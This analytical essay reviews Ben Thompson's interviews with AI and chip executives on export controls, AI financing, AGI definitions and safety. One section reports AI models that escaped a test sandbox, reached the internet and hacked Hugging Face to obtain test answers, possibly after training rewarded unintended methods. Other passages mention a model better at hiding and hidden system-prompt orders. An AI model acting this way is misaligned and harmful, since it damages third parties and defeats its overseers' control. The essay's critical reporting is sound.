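OpenAI also used one of its models to help design the chip. A month before a deadline, the engineers had to choose between studying the model's improvements and letting it find more. They had checks to confirm that the results were correct, so they let it continue. They later found that it had made changes that were on their own list but that they would never have gotten to. Thompson asked whether it was awkward to promote the chip while OpenAI still depended on other suppliers. Brockman said Nvidia remained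 its preferred partner and "we need Nvidia, there's no question about it". OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs.

### Huang's argument against export controls

In September 2022, Huang was relaxed about the first US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. The limits applied to chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips, and he said most of his Chinese customers could use something else. Thompson asked whether the rules would give an entire market a strong reason to leave CUDA, but Huang did not address this. Nvidia made versions of its chips for China with permanently reduced speeds. In 2023, Huang said these still worked in large groups, "but not as effectively".

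By May 2025 he had made Thompson's point his own. The Trump administration had stepped back from the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which would have limited chip sales to many other countries, but it had also banned the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier limits. Huang's argument ran roughly as follows:

1. AI has several layers, which he later listed as power, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. The United States should try to lead in all of them and not protect its models by giving up chip sales.
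2. A computing platform grows by attracting developers. They write software for the chips that most people have, and the software then sells more of those chips.
3. Half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, so a platform shut out of China loses a large share of its developers.
4. China will build advanced AI anyway. It has DeepSeek and the chipmaker Huawei, and restrictions make their engineers try harder.
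5. If Chinese developers build on Chinese chips, those chips will spread abroad along with China's free models, and American companies will lose customers everywhere.

He also cited the cost to Nvidia, which had written off $5.5 billion of chips and given up $15 billion of sales in a market he estimated at $50 billion a year.

The second premise is strong, and Nvidia's history supports it. The third is weaker, because Huang moved from saying that half of AI researchers are Chinese to saying that half of developers are in the Chinese market, although he had just pointed out that many Chinese researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The fifth assumes that access to Nvidia's chips would stop China from wanting its own. By March 2026 Huang had won over the Trump administration, and the Chinese government was the obstacle to sales. He told Thompson he wasn't surprised, because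 "of course, China would like to have their tech stack develop." If so, selling the chips might have delayed Huawei, but it was unlikely to keep China dependent for long.

Thompson did not present him with the case for controls. "For the record, I agree with you," Thompson told him in 2025, and he called it "precisely backwards" to restrict chips while letting China buy the machines that make them. He also called the controls "un-American". He had been more sympathetic when the Biden administration announced its wide-ranging limits in October 2022. Stratechery's *October 2022* (2022) called them logical, though likely to make the status quo more fragile.

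The best case for controls needs only facts that Huang himself supplied. Large models need many fast chips, and weaker connections between them make large systems less effective. Chips are also scarce, so each one that goes to China is one that an American company can't buy. China may catch up eventually, but a delay of a few years is valuable if AI has important military uses, which was Washington's main reason for the rules. Supporters of controls can accept everything Huang says about Chinese talent and still want China to have less computing power. Huang would reply that the delay is short and the loss of the market is permanent. The disagreement depends largely on how long the delay would last, which Thompson never asked Huang to estimate.

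Smuggling makes the delay shorter. In 2025 Thompson mentioned critics who feared that Nvidia's new deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would give China a way to get chips. Huang answered by praising the president's vision and describing what the H20 ban had cost. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. (He had only just returned to the company. Thompson (2026), in *Nvidia Earnings; Office Convergence; OS Wars, AI Edition*, had written on November 18 that he probably wasn't coming back, and the board reinstated him five days later.)

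The admission supports Thompson's view that chips are harder to track than the machines that make them. But buyers willing to break the law to get Nvidia's chips evidently don't think the alternatives are good enough. If those buyers are in China, the controls are having more effect than Huang said.

### Altman's trillion dollars

In October 2025, Thompson asked Altman who would pay for OpenAI's deals, which were worth a trillion dollars. Altman replied, "Yeah, I expect OpenAI revenue to pay for it." Thompson said OpenAI's partners would presumably have to borrow in the meantime. He asked whether OpenAI was acting almost as a guarantor, promising to buy the computing power so that its partners could borrow at lower interest rates. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also help with financing "ahead of revenue". He said he had "some interesting ideas" about how to do this, but didn't describe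 them.

The value of OpenAI's promises to buy computing power depended on its future income. If that income arrived late, its partners would be left with debts and half-empty buildings. The deals also tied the companies to one another. Nvidia had agreed to invest in OpenAI, and OpenAI had arranged to receive shares in Nvidia's rival AMD as it bought AMD's chips. Thompson asked whether Huang knew he was about to become an indirect investor in AMD, and Altman said he didn't know.

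Thompson offered Altman a more flattering way to see all this, from the investor Byrne Hobart's book *Boom*. Some technologies need several industries to expand at the same time, but nobody wants to build a power plant for a data center that may never open, a chip factory for data centers without power, or any of them without customers. In a bubble, everyone invests at once because they expect the others to, so all the parts can be ready together. Altman agreed that he had to provide electricity, buildings, chip factories, consumer demand and a business to pay for it, which he called "a lot of stuff all at once."

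The argument explains why a sensible company might spend before it has the revenue, but it doesn't show that the revenue will come. The coordination also makes a failure worse, because a shortage of customers would hurt all the industries at once. Altman called the spending a company-scale bet and said "we will find out" whether it was right.

His account of supply still held in 2026. When Thompson asked Huang in March what was in shortest supply, Huang said it was close on everything and "You couldn't double anything, really." OpenAI was still short of computing power in September, when Brockman told Thompson that it was possibly the most scalable business ever and that its revenue per employee was "off the charts". He did not give a total revenue figure to compare with the trillion dollars. The commitments kept growing. According to 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an October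 interview with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, OpenAI had also promised to buy several gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

### Could the money run out first?

By August 2026 Thompson was less comfortable than he had been when he interviewed Altman. 龙 reports in *AI热潮的终局，是19世纪铁路泡沫？* that Thompson told the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that he believed in AI but worried whether investors could hold out until it paid off. Technology companies had first spent their own profits and then, in about a year, borrowed all that the bond market would lend them. Google was now selling new shares, and Nvidia was putting together a $500 billion program to raise money from pension funds and insurers. Thompson did not know where the next money would come from.

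He compared this to American railways in the nineteenth century. A railway took decades to repay its cost, but its builders had to borrow for much shorter periods, and in the 1870s the money ran out. Many investors were ruined, although the trains kept running. Thompson thought that if AI went the same way, the most useful things left behind would be power plants and transmission lines. Chips wear out or become outdated much sooner than railway track, so AI investors have less time to recover their money than the railway builders did.

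Thompson also thought Nvidia's profit margins looked better than they were. Nvidia was guaranteeing part of the borrowing of smaller cloud companies, which in return promised to buy computing power until 2030. The guarantees lowered those companies' interest costs, and he regarded them as price cuts that do not appear in Nvidia's margins. Altman had described something similar from the buyer's side ten months earlier. In both cases, a company with good credit backs a weaker one and takes on some of the risk.

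Jassy was much more confident. 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026) reports that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026 and still could not meet demand. It had sold out its capacity for 2026, most of 2027 and a large part of 2028. Amazon Web Services was bringing in AI revenue at a rate of more than $25 billion a year. Jassy answered the railway comparison by saying that Amazon has to start a data center two years ahead but buys the servers only a few months before it needs them, so it can stop buying them if demand weakens. Most customers sign for five years, and Amazon usually recovers the cost of the servers in three.

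This is better evidence than Altman had in 2025, because it consists of signed contracts. But Jassy also said that AI labs were using enormous amounts of the capacity, and several of those labs depend on investors. If the investors stopped paying, some of the contracts would be worth much less. Large companies would then have to replace the investors' money, but Jassy said most of them had not yet built AI into the systems they run their businesses on, because inference still cost about ten times too much.

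Amazon hopes to lower the cost of computing with its Trainium chips, which Jassy said offer 30% to 40% more performance for the price than comparable chips. According to The Enterprise AI Show's *The Super Bowl of Cloud* (2026), Garman, who runs AWS, said on Thompson's podcast that a customer can move from CUDA to Trainium by changing one line of code in PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models. If this is true in practice, Nvidia's hold over developers is much weaker than Huang assumes in his argument about China. But Garman is selling Trainium, and a program that runs on it after one change may still need a lot more work to run fast.

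At the start of December, Garman presented AI agents as the cloud's new customers in *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift* (Furrier, 2026). Agents could use far more computing than people do, since they can work all night and in large numbers. The employers whose budgets Huang was counting on in 2025 will pay for most of it.

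## What the executives said about AGI, safety and regulation

The agents that Huang and Garman expect to use so much computing power are also central to the argument about AGI. In March 2025 Thompson asked Altman for his current definition of AGI, noting that he and OpenAI had offered many. Altman replied that the term had become "almost completely devalued". He said people used it to mean a system that could do a certain share of the economy's work, do many things well, avoid silly mistakes, or improve itself. He thought that AGI had already arrived by many people's definitions, especially if you could bring someone from 2020 to see it.

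When Altman described an agent as something that could go off and do a real chunk of work, Thompson said he considered that AGI. He defined AGI as a system that takes a goal, works out the steps and reaches it consistently, even if it can do only one job. He used "superintelligence" for a system that could do any job. Altman asked whether a great autonomous coding agent from OpenAI would count as AGI to him, and Thompson said yes.

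### A coding agent that takes notes

Eighteen months later coding agents were doing this kind of work, but Thompson wanted something more and now cared about how a system learns. A typical coding agent's model stops changing when training ends. As the agent works, it saves notes on what it has done and found out, and its harness gives the model those notes the next time. If someone deletes the notes, the model has no record of the earlier work.

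Thompson asked Brockman in September 2026 whether this was the end state, or whether AGI would be a model that kept learning by itself. Brockman replied that the important thing was whether the system could learn from you and adapt to your needs, and that whether its memories sat inside the model or on a scratchpad was a detail. He said notes had gone "unreasonably far", and that two years earlier OpenAI would have said models needed to take in much longer texts at once.

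Thompson gave his own answer on September 8 in *Write Things Down*, an article for Stratechery: "AGI is AI that learns continuously." OpenAI's formal definition has nothing to do with memory. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* quotes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The same agent passes or fails depending on whose definition you use:

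| Definition | Does the note-taking coding agent count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson, March 2025: reaches a goal by working out the steps | Yes, if it is reliable | One job is enough, and memory doesn't matter |
| Thompson, September 2026: learns continuously | No | The model itself never changes |
| Brockman: behaves like something that learns and adapts | Yes, if the notes work well enough | How it remembers is a detail |
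| OpenAI's formal definition: beats humans at most valuable work | Not for coding alone | Coding is only one kind of work |

Thompson had joked to Altman that "AI" always meant whatever computers couldn't do yet. His own definition of AGI shifted in the same way. He had promised to accept a good coding agent as AGI but later asked for more. His reason came from planning a home server with help from Claude, whose knowledge stopped in January 2026. Memory prices had risen a lot by August, and Claude could not make sense of them and kept telling him to wait because they would soon fall. A note could have corrected the prices, but it might not have corrected the forecast, which came from an out-of-date picture of the whole market.

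Manton Reece (2026), a software developer, accepted Thompson's new definition but thought the difference had almost disappeared in practice. OpenAI's Codex had learned a remarkable amount about his work from seven megabytes of notes. Brockman's test is probably more useful for deciding what to trust a system to do, because anyone can observe how the system behaves. But the test is vague enough that OpenAI could claim its system has passed it.

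Brockman more or less announced that AGI had arrived, telling Thompson, "I would say we're into the AGI era now," although he was unsure whether the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Huang declared on September 6 that AGI had arrived, which Thompson noted was his second such declaration that year. These statements used to be riskier for OpenAI because its contract with Microsoft referred to AGI. Thompson believed the contract no longer mentioned the term.

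### Altman on rules and on lying

Thompson had long suspected OpenAI of asking for regulation to "pull up the ladder" on would-be competitors. In March 2025 he asked Altman if that was unfair. Altman said that most of what OpenAI had ever called for was a safety testing standard for the world's most advanced models, which would have applied to OpenAI, Google and a tiny number of others. He still thought it was good policy, but most of the world seemed to disagree, and he no longer expected to get it. He found this "a little bit scary" but said it would probably be fine, adding that "not that many people want to destroy the world."

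This answers the simplest version of the charge, because a rule for the leaders would not apply to a small startup. But a startup that caught up would have to meet a standard that its richer rivals could easily afford and had perhaps helped to write. Thompson did not pursue this. He had also asked whether it would be enough for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan to ban state restrictions on AI and declare that training on copyrighted material was fair use. Altman said those things, which would save OpenAI money, would be "very, very good". He no longer expected the rule for the leaders, which would have burdened the company.

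Thompson also wondered whether there was any point in being "precious" about releases when powerful models were already freely available. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 over fears Thompson now found quaint. Altman agreed that OpenAI had been too conservative, but he defended some caution when the risks are unknown. He said AI would spread everywhere, and if a model did something bad, it wouldn't matter whether it was OpenAI's or somebody else's. He still wanted OpenAI to be as responsible as it could.

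Companies give their chatbots a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see. Just before the exchange about regulation, Thompson said that leaked system prompts contain orders not to reveal or say certain things, and asked Altman, "isn't teaching AIs to lie a very big problem?" Altman said "Yeah", and then talked about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose system prompt had included an instruction something like not to say bad things about Musk. He called that stupid and embarrassing, but he thought people had overreacted, because the model was only trying to follow its instructions. Thompson agreed that it was "very earnest" and moved on.

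Altman accepted a serious criticism and answered it with a story about a competitor. Thompson's question also conflated a model refusing to discuss its instructions, which is secrecy, with a model denying that it has any, which is lying. A prompt has no lasting effect on a model. The danger would come from training, if a company rewarded its model for obeying such orders even when that meant misleading the user. Altman didn't say whether OpenAI did this.

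### Moskovitz and the time available

Dustin Moskovitz was much less sure that things would be fine. He co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, and chairs Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He was also an early donor to OpenAI and an observer on Anthropic's board. In *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded on October 10, 2025, he told Thompson that he had stepped down as Asana's chief executive partly because he expected very powerful AI soon.

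Thompson asked Moskovitz if it was a contradiction to push Asana to adopt AI quickly while funding work on AI's dangers. Moskovitz said the better way to go fast was to go slower. He expected "something pretty bad" to happen, after which everyone would become afraid of AI, and Asana and the AI companies would all suffer. He admitted he had not resolved a harder conflict over whether supporting a lab's safety research also helps it build more dangerous models.

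He had once dismissed the subject as science fiction. He used to think that developers would keep a powerful AI disconnected from other computers and turn it off if anything went wrong. He now said of that idea, "That is so dumb. The very first thing we do is connect it to ..." He was most worried that the most impressive demos had the fewest controls, because leaving out permissions is the easiest way to make a demo work.

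Thompson said he wasn't a safety skeptic, but he thought many people who were good at describing the risks had poor solutions. He found it more plausible that competing AIs would keep one another in check than that a regulator would be wise enough to write good rules. He thought the Biden administration had believed too much of the safety argument and had damaged relations with China by imposing chip export controls, a measure it could use only once. He asked what would happen if AI took another 10, 20 or 30 years. Moskovitz replied that his organization had been involved in the work on chip exports, and that he expected the controls to matter because his timelines for AI were short.

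The two men disagreed mainly about how soon dangerous systems would arrive. Delaying a rival by three years is very valuable if those systems are two years away, but if they are 20 years away, the rival catches up anyway and the bad relations remain. Thompson's idea of AIs checking one another also needs time, because several developers have to reach a similar level and defenders have to start using what they build. If one company got far ahead in a few months, nobody could check it. Thompson accepted much of this, saying that his own timeline was medium-term, that he might be totally wrong, and that a much faster takeoff would "change the conversation".

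Moskovitz did not know what would happen, but he thought short timelines were possible, and that this was enough to justify acting. His argument works best for measures that are cheap to repeat. If AI develops slowly, a government that tests the leading models every year has wasted some money, but an export ban is harder to reverse. Altman's testing proposal therefore looks sensible whether Altman or Moskovitz is right about the timeline, which is a better argument for it than the one Altman gave. When people complained about a patchwork of AI regulations, Moskovitz's reaction was, "Can we have one first?", but he did not support the open letter calling for a pause.

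### The Hugging Face incident

Nine months later, a model got out onto the internet. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had caught an AI agent attacking its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

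OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing how well its models could hack with the usual safeguards off. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never planned to release. They broke out of their test environment, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI said all the evidence suggested that they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It later shut down the research model.

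Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on June 27, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, a team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged the behavior by sometimes rewarding models that succeeded through unintended methods.

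Altman remarked on how few people want to destroy the world, but that doesn't prevent this kind of accident, since nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face.

### Thompson challenges Brockman

Brockman told Thompson that Astra was "our most aligned model yet" and that a lot of the computing power behind it had gone into safety and alignment. When Thompson asked whether marketing was the reason OpenAI called AI a tool, Brockman said that the description reflected a basic value, and that people had to keep their judgment, oversight and control over AI forever.

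In a discussion of security, Thompson asked Brockman whether defenders would have to trust AI completely, since attackers don't mind breaking things and defenders have to keep everything running. Brockman said it could be acceptable to use work nobody had fully inspected if there were other checks, but a person had to remain accountable for the result. Thompson pointed out that attackers aren't accountable to anyone. Brockman responded by describing what he calls the Defender's Window, a period in which defenders can use the strongest models before attackers have anything as good. He thought every company should behave as if an incident had already happened. OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing the company and used Astra to find weaknesses in its own systems and help fix them.

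Thompson said that was "all great and fine", but OpenAI had not seemed particularly concerned about security before the incident. He asked, "Why didn't you do this before?" The window had been open for a while, he said, and OpenAI had also failed to use it.

Brockman first replied that OpenAI had run the test inside a sandbox meant to isolate the models. Thompson interrupted to say that OpenAI clearly hadn't tested the sandbox enough, and that if it had wanted to test for vulnerabilities, "I guess you did that." Brockman said the models had been very creative. He added that OpenAI had seen the problem coming and had started a program in February to give trusted defenders access to its models. Thompson answered that OpenAI had talked about this in February but hadn't used its models to test its own sandbox.

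Brockman then shifted his argument, saying that the instinct to restrict powerful models had delayed defenders and that older models would have found much less. "I think now is the time," he said, though he conceded that a couple of months earlier might have been too. Thompson called this "kind of a valid point" and asked how a company avoids putting off work forever because a future AI will do it better. Brockman said that OpenAI had not simply waited, and that early in 2026 it had put some of its best engineers to work on a new sandbox, as secure as they could make it on cloud computers.

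Brockman's argument about older models is weak. OpenAI didn't need Astra to find the hole in its sandbox, because the models it was testing found it. If OpenAI had first told those models to look for ways out and report them, it could have closed the hole before the hacking test began. But it would have needed a safe place to run that check, which it lacked.

Four days after publishing the interview, Thompson wrote that OpenAI "clearly didn't put much effort" into hardening its systems. He objected, though, to Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents as a conspiracy. He argued that they had no will or morals of their own, and that OpenAI had given them a goal without saying what they should not do. He was probably right to avoid the word "conspiracy". But if training had rewarded models for getting around obstacles, better instructions would fix only part of the problem, because the models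 would already have that tendency.

### Fewer rules and more control

Brockman said OpenAI had spent much of the year writing instructions showing its models how to do things properly. Many of those instructions now made Astra perform worse, because it could find better ways on its own. "Too many rules," said Thompson. Brockman compared such instructions to training wheels, which help at first but get in the way once you go faster.

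Thompson's last question was about control. If the advice is to give AIs fewer rules and let them work things out, he asked, "isn't that ultimately about them being uncontrollable?" Brockman said this was central to the current moment. OpenAI had standards for safety, security, alignment and capability and wanted to advance them together, he said, but safety, security and alignment were almost becoming the bottleneck to development. He said OpenAI could see a way to monitorability, meaning that people can follow what a model is doing and why. He pointed to the company's people, track record and mission, and concluded that it was building controllable systems step by step.

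Brockman could have given a better answer by distinguishing advice about how to write code from limits on which computers an agent can reach. A company can drop the advice without losing any control if it keeps the limits. He had said a few minutes earlier that companies still needed to build firm controls, but he then applied the training wheels comparison to both controls and advice. That leaves open the possibility that OpenAI will loosen real restrictions once it considers a model well enough aligned.

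### Altman supports a slowdown

Altman's position had changed by then. In June 2026 he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Semafor reported that after the Hugging Face incident, he said on a podcast that it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". He no longer sounded indifferent to whose model did something bad. In Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, he explained why OpenAI had slowed parts of its frontier research and delayed a major training run.

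On September 12, eight days after the Brockman interview, Amodei published his call to slow down AI development. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He also promised to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks.

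This goes further than the testing he wanted in 2025, because a slowdown would delay the next model, while a test checks one that is finished or nearly finished. The politics had also changed since Altman doubted that frontier models would ever face special rules. By July 2026, fears about hacking had twice pushed the Trump administration into what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called "improvised regulation", first of Anthropic's models and then of OpenAI's.

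The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei's plan would concentrate power with Anthropic, which is close to what Thompson had said about OpenAI. The charge is stronger against a slowdown than against testing, because a slowdown can keep the leading companies ahead. Zuckerberg had already argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". Altman's promise about evaluators was specific enough to check later, but he supported pacing without giving a speed or a date.

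### What Thompson did not ask

In March 2025 Thompson asked Altman whether safety testing would hurt competitors, but he did not ask how it would work, including who would run the tests and whether OpenAI would have to hold back a model that failed. Altman had just said he didn't expect a law, so the obvious next question was whether OpenAI would hold itself to the same standard without one.

The largest gap in the Brockman interview was the claim about alignment. Thompson never asked how OpenAI had measured it or what Astra still got wrong. OpenAI's safety overview compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, so "better aligned" may not mean very much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's safety tests. On September 9, the company added a warning to it that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across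 settings".

Thompson also needed to follow up on Brockman's confidence about monitorability. On the day the interview appeared, The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) ran with a headline saying that OpenAI admitted Astra was better at hiding. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra was also the first model to reach OpenAI's "critical" level for hacking ability. Thompson told Brockman that he had not seen everything OpenAI was going to publish, so he can be excused for missing the details, but he could still have asked what result would have stopped the release.

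He could have asked more about the incident itself. He did not ask why the staff on call let the test continue after the June alarm, or what OpenAI had done about training that rewarded the wrong behavior, though he may have recorded the interview before he could read the technical report. If OpenAI started building the new sandbox early in the year, he could also have asked whether it was ready by July and, if so, why the hacking test ran somewhere else.

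He also did not ask how fast OpenAI thought it should go. Brockman used the word "pacing" twice in his last answer. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported on September 8 that Pachocki hoped the whole industry would slow down. Brockman had not said whether he agreed.
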